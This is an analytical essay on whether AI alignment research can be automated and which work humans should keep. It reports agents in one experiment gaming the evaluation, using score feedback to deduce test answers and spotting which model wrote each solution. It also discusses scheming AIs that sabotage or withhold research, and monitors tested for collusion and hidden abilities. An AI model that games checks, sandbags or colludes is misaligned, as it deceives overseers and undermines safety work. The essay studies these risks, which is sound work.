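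The author deliberately avoided saying when AI would automate anything, and agreed with another reader that once AI had automated one of these fields, it would soon automate the others. If that is right, someone who spends a year changing fields might gain only a few months of work that AI can't do.

Africa's approach of sorting tasks is more useful to the interpretability researcher. Her field includes training sparse autoencoders to specification, working out what their features mean, and deciding what should count as an explanation. Africa forecasts that AI will take over these tasks at quite different times. The researcher could move from training autoencoders to deciding what should count as an explanation without leaving interpretability, and she would already know most of the background.

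Unlike Africa's five properties, the ranking does account for whether anyone will want to automate the work. AI may become capable of research that no company ever asks it to do.

### Problems that decision-makers don't recognise

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers recognise it and are therefore unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains unsolved. They may well deploy an AI despite an illegible problem, which is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot.

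On this account, solving legible problems may do harm. Suppose leaders understand one problem that will take eight more years to solve but not another that will take ten. They deploy when the first is solved, two years before the second is. If extra researchers solve the first problem in five years, leaders deploy five years before the second is solved. Explaining the second problem well enough might persuade them to wait for its solution. Wei Dai therefore considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it, and a higher priority than working directly on legible or illegible problems.

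Wei Dai had the idea while trying to understand an unexpectedly bad feeling about the news that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Wei Dai had wanted more philosophers to work on alignment for years, but really wanted them to work on the illegible problems. A reader suggested that Carlsmith could make those problems legible to Anthropic's employees, and Wei Dai hoped that he would.

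Companies will presumably point their AI agents at problems they recognise, so automation might cut the eight-year problem to two years whether or not any human helps. That would leave much less time to solve the obscure problem. A person who kept working on the eight-year problem would do less harm than Wei Dai feared, but also less good, because she would barely affect when it gets solved.

Still, illegible problems aren't necessarily the ones AI will do last. An agent could be very good at a problem that nobody thinks to give it, in which case the scarce human contribution is asking the question. In a follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Wei Dai admits to some hopelessness about explaining all these problems to the relevant people, and suggests that future AI advisers might understand them. Those advisers would need to be competent at philosophy. The same list of problems includes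 this requirement as a condition for AI-assisted safety research, and Wei Dai thinks people largely fail to recognise it too.

Readers objected most strongly to the assumption that leaders would stop for a problem they understood. One pointed out that alignment problems are visibly unsolved today, yet development continues. About a week after the Grok chatbot's "MechaHitler" incident, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with its developer, xAI. If leaders deploy regardless, solving the problems they know about is simply useful, and explaining obscure ones to them doesn't delay deployment. The same reader worried that a problem's legibility might correlate fairly well with its importance, in which case Wei Dai's advice would draw scarce talent away from urgent problems.

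This reader also asked which of the philosophical problems couldn't wait until after AGI, if the AGI would let people correct it. Jenner had asked a similar question about interpretability. If people can safely leave a problem unsolved for another twenty years, the difficulty of automating it isn't a reason to start now. But people would have to decide when and how to correct such an AGI, and Wei Dai worries that they could get the moral questions badly wrong.

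Wei Dai also anticipated a reply, based on Christiano's views, that working on a familiar problem is sometimes the way to reach a more obscure one. Researchers who align current models may learn things they will need to align much more capable systems. Wei Dai would dispute the details and ask whether it would be better to aim for still more obscure problems.

### Moving part of the field

Jenner had a similar doubt about his own argument. He thought it was hard to develop new concepts or research agendas without any empirical work, so people might need to run some experiments now even if AI could run them much faster later. He agreed with a reader who suggested that doing the work by hand might teach people how to automate it, but he thought the type and amount of empirical work would be quite different if its purpose was to support something else. For example, someone trying to define a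 good explanation might need to explain five small networks very carefully, but wouldn't need to catalogue ten thousand features.

He also didn't much trust his forecasts of which research AI would automate early, so he suggested that the field's portfolio perhaps shouldn't look extremely different from the one people would choose if they ignored automation. But people can probably say something about what AI will do first, and he thought that should shift the portfolio to some extent.

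Jenner gave no figure for the size of the shift, but the worked example suggests that it could be fairly large at first. Suppose the AI team divides its year equally between the two kinds of work, and a human researcher can add either 2 conceptual results or 4 empirical ones. If AI remains poor at conceptual work, the team produces 20 empirical results and 1 conceptual one, so she could raise the conceptual total to 3 or the empirical total to 24. If AI turns out to be good at conceptual work, the team produces 20 of each, and she could raise the conceptual total to 22 or the empirical total to 24. She therefore loses little by choosing conceptual work if AI turns out to be good at it, but if she chooses empirical work and AI remains poor at conceptual work, the field misses the chance to triple its conceptual output.

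This reasoning weakens as more people move. If AI remains poor at concepts and five people have already switched, the field has 11 conceptual results a year, and a sixth person raises that to 13, an increase of 18%. She would increase empirical results by 20%, so if proportional increases matter, she should stay with experiments. The figures are invented, so the exact crossing point is meaningless, but the first few people to move add much more than later ones, even when everybody has the same skills.

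One researcher usually can't replicate a field's portfolio of agendas by spending a fifth of her week on the theory of agents, so it makes more sense for a few people to move completely. The best candidates have some of the background the new work requires and run experiments that AI agents can already reproduce. A researcher whose experiments show theorists which definitions fail should probably keep running them, with as much help from AI agents as she can get.

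## The opposing view: put people on making automated research reliable

Suppose half of the AI team's 40 empirical results in the worked example are wrong in ways nobody has noticed. A researcher who spends the year on theory adds 2 conceptual results. If she instead builds a test that passes 18 of the 20 sound results and only 2 of the 20 unsound ones, 90% of the results that pass are sound, compared with 50% before testing. The next year the agents produce 400 results and her test works on those too, whereas a second year of theory would add another 2.

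The case against moving to slow theory depends largely on this leverage. Work that makes automated research reliable becomes more valuable as AI does more research, which could eventually include theory. The leverage also applies to mistakes, because if her test misses a kind of error, the agents may repeat it hundreds of times with her approval.

Carlsmith set out a detailed version of the argument in April 2025. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the researcher Jan Leike for AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. An aligned superintelligence could do that, so an MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. People might manage to build an MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence unaided. Carlsmith used to think about how hard alignment would be for humans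 working alone, but now considers that the wrong question.

If he is right, nobody has to finish Soares's 25-year chains before AGI arrives. People only have to build AI they can trust to take over the research. That AI could then work on the chains, perhaps much faster, provided nobody builds something more dangerous in the meantime.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

To trust such an AI, people need a way to tell whether its research is good. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. You can judge a textbook on string theory by checking its claims, or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. Most judgements mix the two. A detective believes a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence from an extraordinarily good liar.

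Researchers usually have decent evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work, but less evidence that an AI is. So they need to check the AI's output more carefully or learn more about how it behaves. Checking is hardest for conceptual research, where people can't even agree about each other's work. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky, who complained that effective altruists, a community interested in AI risk, had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano.

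Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical alignment research because it resembles physics or biology, where people have a good record of telling strong work from weak. For example, researchers found that models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated ways. People can dispute why this happens, but each explanation implies a prediction about the effects of other training, which researchers can test by running that training.

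Alignment researchers also have unusually good access to what they study. They can run one model thousands of times, read its internal activity and change a single component, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Their experiments run at computer speed and often need less computing power than capabilities experiments do. But Carlsmith says that if the ordinary first stage of training produced schemers (AIs that deceive people to gain power), researchers might have to compare many ways of doing that stage, which would be very expensive.

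### From automated experiments to automated theory

Carlsmith expects large numbers of automated experiments to show which methods of supervision work. In one experiment, two AIs debate a question before a judge who doesn't know the answer, and researchers who do know it check whether the judge picks correctly. Agents could try hundreds of versions. In another, researchers keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. They then ask physicists from other specialties, who couldn't judge the work unaided, to use the AI to reproduce those results.

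Similar experiments are harder in philosophy or forecasting, but Carlsmith thinks some are possible. Researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI help lets those people catch them. They could ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. They could also build a simulated civilization and check the AI's predictions against its later history.

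Agents could also study how an AI's behaviour generalizes from work people can check to work they can't. Say people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They train the AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence about how it will do on level 3.

One reader pointed out a flaw in this last experiment that doesn't depend on the AI scheming. An AI might learn to give correct answers or answers that look correct to people. People judge well at levels 1 and 2, so both kinds of AI get the same marks there, and they behave differently only at level 3. The experiment with planted mistakes is better in this respect. Someone knows where the mistakes are but the judges don't, so researchers can see whether the AI is helping the judges or just persuading them. They would still have to assume that the AI behaves the same way when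 nobody knows the answer.

Carlsmith argues that people don't necessarily have to do a lot of conceptual research before they can automate it, just as they wouldn't necessarily have to do much physics to build an AI physicist. He is "cautiously optimistic" that an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he thinks people will still need to do some conceptual work to combine the experimental evidence into a judgement of whether the AI is safe, and he allows that they may need to do much more.

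### What has to go right

Carlsmith says that to automate alignment research safely, people have to deal with scheming, commit enough time and resources, and find adequate ways to evaluate the research, especially the conceptual part.

Scheming makes evaluation harder because a schemer may sabotage its work in ways designed to escape notice, or hold back good research it could have done. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first AIs able to do expert-level alignment research won't be schemers. If they would scheme by default, people might detect and prevent it. Failing that, people could try to get useful research out of schemers under heavy safeguards, a prospect he says should scare us. They would then have to rely almost entirely on checking the output, so he is more hopeful about getting experiments than philosophy from a schemer.

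Carlsmith calls the resource problems extremely serious and says he has no especially fancy answer to them. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Fitting AI systems to each research task is tedious, and companies have to devote computing power to the resulting systems. Above all, people need time. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to do all this in a rush while AI capabilities are exploding, so he wants developers to hold back even if the automation succeeds.

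### Hobbhahn's preparations

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that people should already be preparing to automate safety work. In what he calls pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people designed, with small changes for each case. In research automation, AI also comes up with the ideas and tests them. He thought AI could already run many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical that it could do the research.

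Most fields contain some of each, as these examples from Hobbhahn show.

| Field | Work AI could take over early | Work that is harder to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluations | Building complex test environments from a written specification | Deciding which threats to test for |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Running thousands of attacking agents at once | Inventing completely new kinds of attack |
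| Monitoring | Trying out different prompts and training data for a monitor | Setting up training in which monitors and attackers compete |
| Interpretability | Labelling features and checking the labels | Finding a new approach to the whole field |

Hobbhahn wants safety teams to build pipelines that improve as soon as somebody plugs in a better model. One example is trusted monitoring, in which a model that people have reason to trust watches a more capable one. Before a new model arrives, the team prepares tests for whether it hides its abilities, would collude with the model it is supposed to watch, or is badly misaligned. If the new model passes, the team can start using it as a monitor the day it arrives.

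He also recommends preparing for AI that does research. Researchers should develop measures of progress that agents can't easily game, because people may have to choose among thousands of proposals with little time to understand each one. In some fields, he suggests, researchers should spend a meaningful share of their time writing proposals for AI to carry out later instead of doing the projects themselves. They should also look for safety methods that improve predictably with more computing power, and he asks which method could turn $1 billion of computing power into a predictable increase in safety.

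Other preparations take time however clever the AI is. A company may need months or years to improve its physical security or change its culture, and a safety team may need to persuade management to give it computing power that everyone else also wants.

Hobbhahn expects almost all of this preparation to become obsolete once AIs match top safety researchers. He still thinks it is worth doing for a head start of a few months or years, so that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe. Carlsmith similarly worries that people may waste scarce time on automation that would be far easier with a slightly better model.

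Hobbhahn's advice about writing proposals works best for parallelizable research, and he says it may suit very sequential research less well.

Hobbhahn also thinks a lack of new concepts limits progress in scalable oversight more than the speed of experiments does, and he expects many projects in the field to be harder to automate than a typical capabilities project. If he is right, running many more automated experiments might help scalable oversight less than Carlsmith hopes, at least until people have better ideas to test. Some of those ideas may have to come from the theorists whom the opposing view would move to making automated research reliable.

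### Designing the test

In April 2026 Wen and colleagues reported that their agents had far outperformed two human researchers on the weak-to-strong problem. They concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says only that evaluation "could become" the bottleneck, and adds that the team chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

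The experiment shows what designing an evaluation involves. Wen and colleagues used three sets of tasks, in which a model judged chat responses, mathematical answers or computer code. They made sure a model couldn't succeed by remembering its training data. For the coding tasks, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone didn't predict whether a solution was correct. They also took solutions from several language models, so that no single model's style would be a clue. But the agents worked out which solutions came from the same model, and which of these groups were more often right.

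Other agents did not use the weak teacher. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, and another ran the code to see whether it worked. Neither method helps people supervise an AI smarter than they are.

Even the score gave away answers. The agents couldn't see the correct answers to the test, but they could submit predictions and receive a value for performance gap recovered. If the test has $n$ questions and an agent changes one wrong answer to a right one, the student's accuracy rises by $1/n$, so the score rises by

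$$\Delta\text{PGR} = \frac{1}{n(c-w)}.$$

With 1,000 questions and a gap of 20 percentage points between teacher and ceiling, correcting one answer raises the score by 0.005. An agent can therefore change one answer, see whether the score goes up or down, and learn which answer was right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still cheated in the same ways.

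None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Designing a test like this isn't routine experimental work, because nobody has a standard procedure for finding the next loophole, and somebody still has to decide whether a high score would mean progress on the original worry. It also differs from long theoretical work, because researchers find out within days or weeks that a test has failed, and different teams can build different tests at the same time. An interpretability researcher who took this up would probably use much of what she already knows.

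Anthropic's later work depends on people having already done this. Its August 2026 follow-up used benchmarks to judge whether an agent's fix for an alignment failure worked, to avoid the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which errors slip past flawed human judgement. But as Anthropic notes, researchers at the company and elsewhere had developed those benchmarks and the automated auditing tools. If a benchmark measures the wrong thing, the results still depend on flawed human judgement, made earlier by the people who designed it.

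People also still have to check the work, and Anthropic wants them to inspect both the agents' results and their methods. This is manageable for now, because Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect that to change if researchers train agents only to get good results.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal for testing how good people are at this kind of inspection. Testers would give safety researchers faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them, and see whether they notice. If they miss fairly simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to catch subtle ones. The author has since said that the design mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar approach might.

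AI may also learn to design evaluations quite soon. Hobbhahn thinks specialized AIs could build and maintain millions of good evaluations at least one generation before AI can automate AI research in general, though people would at first choose which threats to test for. He means tests of how models behave, and tests of whether research is sound may be harder to automate. Still, a researcher who takes up this work should expect AI to take over parts of it, as with her old experiments, and the argument for doing it is that people need the tests early.

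### Missing ideas in ordinary science

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected that Carlsmith underestimates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual judgement. He had recently looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Wentworth thought one of the experiments wasn't measuring what the researchers believed, because the chemical can clear the gap between two cells before the cells have reabsorbed it. A strict empiricist would instead repeat both experiments, get the same two numbers, and conclude that biology is messy. Wentworth expected that some of Carlsmith's examples of good empirical alignment research also don't measure what the researchers believe they do.

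Carlsmith agreed about the thinking, but said he defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it. If an AI suggested that the two experiments measure different things, scientists could probably test the suggestion.

Wentworth replied that this only helps when the AI makes the suggestion. If you ask an AI whether a paper is missing an important idea, you can usually check an idea it names, but you can't check its answer that the paper looks fine. Carlsmith thought capabilities researchers face much the same problem, since an AI that proposes a better model design might have missed an even better one. He was looking for reasons why alignment would be harder to automate than other research, and he didn't count general pessimism about training AI as one. Wentworth roughly agreed, and both expected commercial pressure to make AI better at the kind of thinking ordinary science needs.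 But Wentworth added that this might take quite different training methods, which could produce AIs unlike today's.

Carlsmith's comparison is a good answer to whether AI can learn to do the research, but it is less reassuring about whether people can rely on that research, because the consequences of missing something are so different. A company that misses a better model design loses some efficiency, but if it misses a flaw in its argument that an AI is safe, it might not get a second attempt, as Carlsmith's own essay points out.

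Researchers can partly measure what an AI reviewer misses. Suppose they plant 20 flaws in a set of papers, and the reviewer finds 18 of them along with 9 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there were probably about 10 real flaws, so the reviewer missed about one. But people can only plant the kinds of flaw they already know about, and Wentworth's example is a flaw that the experimenters hadn't thought of.

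### Whether capabilities research has an advantage

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that many industries need to evaluate work that has no simple score. If companies solve this problem for biology or product design, alignment researchers may be able to use the solution.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubted that companies need to solve it. A business that hires a poor head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers. Byrnes imagined giving an AI $100,000, asking it to make $1 billion, and promising it a reward if nobody has found any wrongdoing a year after the money arrives. The owner wouldn't need to understand the AI's plans. The same arrangement fails for alignment, because if the AI takes over, it is too late to withhold the reward.

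Carlsmith had anticipated part of this in his essay, noting that results that take years to arrive provide training signal slowly and in small amounts. Byrnes answered that people reached the moon without training on earlier moon landings, so a capable AI might not need that training either. If he is right, alignment researchers can't count on industry to solve evaluation. That would seriously undermine Carlsmith's optimism, but it would also give people another reason to work on evaluation now.

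Wei Dai argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, or later by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, and they can recover from a failure and try again. Alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong. If this difference is inherent, working harder on automated alignment will not remove it. Wei Dai concluded that society would need laws or norms to slow capabilities research down. Carlsmith basically agreed. He thought it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, and he considered it important for developers to hold back in any case.

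This does little to support a move to theory. Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times faster, and better evaluation raises the speed-up in alignment research from twofold to fivefold. Alignment still falls behind, but more slowly than it would if people had worked on theory at human speed instead of improving evaluation.

### Where the two views part

Under both views, people would do less routine experimental work. Jenner wanted to postpone work that AI will soon speed up, while Hobbhahn wants some researchers to describe such projects for AI to carry out. The same project can fit both views, such as Jenner's example of deciding what counts as a good explanation in interpretability. Our interpretability researcher might build small networks whose workings she already knows, and check whether the agents' explanations recover those workings.

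The two views disagree about whether a theorist should spend the next several years studying the nature of agents and goals. According to the argument for moving, AI will take over this work late, so people should start now. If Carlsmith is right about what an alignment MVP requires, most of the work can wait for AI that people have learned to trust. One reader of Hobbhahn's post feared that waiting would fail because automated experiments could succeed so well that AI would start improving itself before anyone had a theory that would still hold for a superintelligence. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much untestable theory people need before they can safely let AI do the rest.

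## Whether work that is hard to divide is also hard to automate

Africa used five properties of a task to forecast how soon AI would take it over, and how well people can divide the work was not one of them. The argument for moving to theory often assumes that work which is hard to divide is also hard to automate. Agent foundations makes this easy to believe because it is hard to divide and hard to check, takes years, and starts from questions that nobody has stated precisely. Other kinds of research can have some of these properties without the others.

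| Kind of research | Can many people work on it at once? | Can people check the result? | Does it come in short pieces? | Is the question precise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Often not, within one proof | Yes, by computer | Often not | Yes |
| Building datasets | Yes | Mostly | No | Mostly |
| Training runs that each build on the last | No | Mostly | Depends on the run | Yes |
| Weighing safety evidence | Partly | Not reliably | Sometimes | No |
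| Agent foundations | Mostly not | Proofs yes, definitions no | No | No |

These entries are rough, and individual projects will differ. A proof might need forty steps that each use the one before, so a second mathematician has little to do until the first has finished. But a computer can check the whole proof once somebody has written it in a formal language. Weighing safety evidence is nearly the opposite, because people can divide the reading but might all accept the same wrong assumption, and no test would reveal it.

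AI's rapid progress in mathematics would be surprising if serial work were generally hard to automate.

### Choosing what to hand to AI

One alignment researcher has proposed five questions for deciding which problems people should give to large numbers of AI agents:

- How easily could the work look like progress without being any?
- How well can many agents work on it at once?
- How easily can people find parts of it that take little time?
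- How quickly would it help to align superintelligent AI?
- Would AI companies recognise the problem as worth working on?

Whether work can be done in parallel is a separate question from whether it can be split into short tasks. A hundred teams can build a hundred datasets without speaking to each other, yet each dataset may take months. If an agent can only manage tasks of a day or so, a hundred copies won't finish any of the datasets unless someone splits them up further. In debugging a training run, by contrast, each fix depends on the result of the last one, so extra agents don't help much, but each step is short enough for one agent to do.

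A long project can go wrong even if each step is short. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The agent goes back and fixes the mistakes it detects, but it builds the rest of the project on the ones it misses.

The researcher also makes a rough forecast based on task length. In the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress, AI can replace an AGI project's programmers once it can complete tasks that would take 130 years of human work. If replacing alignment researchers requires a similar time horizon, which the researcher admits is a naive assumption, the model implies that this will happen around 2031. Any field that people can split into two-hour tasks would speed up well before then.

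The danger of false progress has a precedent in interpretability. When many people joined the field, they could get impressive results from methods that accounted for 40–60% of some behaviour, but what people cared about may have been in the last 1%. Agents that produced such results a thousand times faster would make the problem worse, even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone.

A problem can also stay with people because no company wants to automate it. The researcher's extreme example is infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn when the world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right. Even if it turned out to be the best way to solve alignment, companies would be unlikely to give it all their automated researchers. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* adds that problems that are obscure to leaders are probably also obscure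 to researchers and funders, and therefore neglected. Such neglect is a good reason for a person to take up infra-Bayesianism, but it doesn't indicate whether AI would be good at it.

### Long tasks and vague ones

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at a task. If people can easily tell success from failure, they can run it five times, and the chance that at least one attempt works is $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%. If they can't tell, they have no way to choose among the five answers.

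Kwa points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that a 50% time horizon of a certain length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task. He says some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more human work to fix.

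Vagueness by itself may not hold AI back for long either. Someone looking for a security flaw in a web browser can't say beforehand where it is or what it will look like, but a working attack proves that it exists. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which covers projects including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL, reports that the rate at which people report such flaws rose dramatically in 2026. Agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects that mistakes remain. Searching for flaws is also easy to divide, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the acceleration came from being able to check the results.

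### What happens when agents share serial work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single AI agent against four kinds of agent team on six sets of tasks, giving them all the same tools, instructions and total computing power. On financial analysis, which divides well, the best team had a coordinator and did 80.8% better than the single agent. On a planning game in which each move constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. If the single agent had solved 50 of 100 tasks in each case, the best team would have solved about 90 financial tasks, and the worst team 15 planning tasks.

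Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to coordination. Agents have to compress what they know into messages, and exchanging those messages leaves less of the team's fixed budget for reasoning. By the paper's measure, agents working independently also amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work before combining it.

A single AI agent beat the teams at planning, so the experiment doesn't show that serial research is safe from AI. It shows that splitting a serial task among several agents is a bad idea when total computing power is fixed. It doesn't show how well one agent can do such a task, or what would happen if each extra agent brought its own computing power. A planning game is also very different from a theory that takes decades to develop.

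*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect AI to need time for serial work. It compares easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle, you can fill in many squares independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard one, each square depends on others, and you have to follow a long chain of reasoning. A hundred easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

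Their formal definition concerns how the number of successive steps grows with the size of the problem. For an input of size $N$, a problem is parallel if a circuit whose width is polynomial in $N$ can solve it with a depth of only about

$$(\log N)^i$$

for some fixed $i$. A problem is inherently serial if no such circuit can. Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can't solve inherently serial problems in general. But a model that writes out its reasoning step by step can use each step to compute the next. So it can do serial work, provided it has time to take enough steps.

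Liu and colleagues hypothesize that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial. They caution that their claims are about the hardest cases, and that many practical problems may have parallel shortcuts or good approximate answers. If a problem does need a million successive steps, a person has to take them too, and is unlikely to take them faster than a computer.

### A ceiling on the number of researchers

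Serial work does take away one large advantage of AI, which is that a company can run a great many copies of it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, builds this into a model of economic growth. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI. In his model, what counts is effective research input, and the scarcer of two resources determines it. Raw input consists of researchers, human or AI, and their equipment. "Parallelization technology" consists of the tools for dividing research, coordinating it and putting the results back together. If $R$ is the raw input and $P$ is the most that current tools can put to use at once, effective input is

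$$E = \min(R, P).$$

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and tools that would let 500 work together productively. If it adds 100,000 AI researchers, its effective input rises only from 100 to 500, and the rest contribute nothing. Standard growth models have no such ceiling. They allow for diminishing returns, but enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. He says that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

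He applies the model to AI research that no longer needs people. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. What happens next depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the ceiling makes no difference, and progress explodes whenever the standard models predict that it will.
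- If parallelization technology improves more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If parallelization technology improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these is right, and says hardly anyone has studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would show when additional agents start repeating each other's work. In the paper behind his essay, he also suggests studying past solutions to the same problem to see whether each improvement works without the others. People could have found independent improvements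 at the same time, but probably had to find them in order if they help only in combination.

He gives two reasons for the ceiling, which have quite different implications for alignment. First, experiments have serial depth, since parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or similar advances shorten each one. Second, researchers have to coordinate their thinking by making plans that don't overlap and learning from each other's results.

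Coordination will probably become much easier when AI does the research. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Soares complained that strong alignment theorists tend to start their own research directions, but copies of one AI could all start from the same idea of the problem and combine their results.

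Copies of the same AI might all start from the same wrong idea. Trammell says that today's copies have highly correlated biases, and suggests that two physicists as different as Einstein and Bohr might have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. If ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw, they will all miss it about once in ten billion cases if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if their blind spots are identical. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is much easier to modify than a brain.

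Recent tests of agents are consistent with a ceiling but don't establish one. METR (2026) says agents outperform people when both have a small budget but fall behind when both have a large one. Agents might use extra money badly because they coordinate poorly, or because they get stuck on long problems with or without help. METR's examples are tests from 2024 and 2025, and it expects the pattern to break down eventually.

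If only four researchers can usefully work on agent foundations at once, a human who moves into the field competes with one AI for a place, whereas in interpretability she would compete with ten thousand. Her comparative advantage is therefore greater in agent foundations. But she still loses the place if a single AI can do the work much faster than she can, because a full field has no use for a fifth researcher, human or AI.

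### How much faster one AI could work

Trammell's ceiling limits the number of researchers, which leaves another way to speed up serial work: make one researcher think faster. If a project takes $T$ years, a fraction $f$ of that time goes on thinking, and AI does the thinking $k$ times as fast, the new length is

$$T' = T\left[(1-f) + \frac{f}{k}\right].$$

If one of Soares's 25-year pieces is 90% thinking, it contains 22.5 years of thought and 2.5 years of everything else, such as waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 20 times as fast cuts the thinking to just over a year and the whole project to about 3.6 years. If the project is only half thinking, it still takes about 13 years, because the other 12.5 years are unaffected, and even infinitely fast thinking would save only a few more months.

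These numbers weaken the argument for moving. Agent foundations is probably closer to 90% thinking than most alignment research is, since theorists rarely wait for training runs. Faster thinking would therefore speed it up more than most alignment research, even though it is harder to speed up by adding researchers than nearly any other field.

The formula simplifies a lot. Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* presents a more general economic model, which also starts from the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them, but adds the strength of bottlenecks. The formula assumes a strong bottleneck, meaning that nobody can finish the project without the slow parts. In the 90% case, the speed-up increases those parts from a tenth of the project's length to more than two thirds. OpenAI expects something similar in its own research. Its staff are running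 more experiments per person than at any time since it began keeping track in January 2025, but it warns that the tasks AI is worst at will take up more of their effort, and that computing power may increasingly limit progress.

Jeff Dean of Google has reportedly said that even an infinitely fast model would make agents only two to three times as productive, because they spend so long waiting for tools built for people. By the formula, thinking would account for half to two thirds of their time. This estimate applies to today's tools, which companies are trying to make faster, and a theorist needs fewer tools.

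### Whether AI already thinks faster than people

A speed-up of 20 times is an assumption, and it's hard to say how realistic it is. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Real-Time Inflection*, an unsigned blog post from 2026, gives speeds of 30–100 tokens a second for most leading models, and over 1,000 for one that runs on a chip the size of a dinner plate. If those figures are right, special hardware can make a model ten to thirty times faster, but the figures come from different models, so the hardware may not explain the whole difference. The post also describes a system that takes minutes to work on a single hard problem.

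*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, disputes the comparison. It assumes the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. A leading model of the time needed between $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$ operations to produce one token, so a computer as powerful as a brain could run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. The essay concludes that those models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

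Critics replied that a model producing 50 tokens a second writes about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what a programmer writes, if you ignore quality. But quality matters, and speed alone shows little, since a pocket calculator is also faster than anyone at arithmetic.

The relevant measure for the 25-year project is how long an AI takes to do the same thinking equally well. Say a theorist needs an hour to work through an argument, and an AI needs 20,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the AI finishes in under seven minutes, nine times as fast as the theorist. If the AI has worse judgement and follows twenty wrong paths before finding the right one, it takes over two hours, longer than the theorist. But with a reliable test for wrong paths, it could try all twenty-one paths at once and again finish in about seven minutes.

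Companies can also run fewer copies of an AI and make each copy faster. One rough estimate is that a company willing to cut the AI's total output by a factor of $k$ can run each copy $k^2$ times as fast, up to quite large values of $k$. If it accepts a fifth of the output, each copy runs 25 times as fast. Since output is the number of copies multiplied by their speed, the company would then be running 1/125 as many copies. The harder a problem is to divide, the more a company gains from this trade. It would work very well for research that only four researchers can work on at once, but terribly for building datasets.

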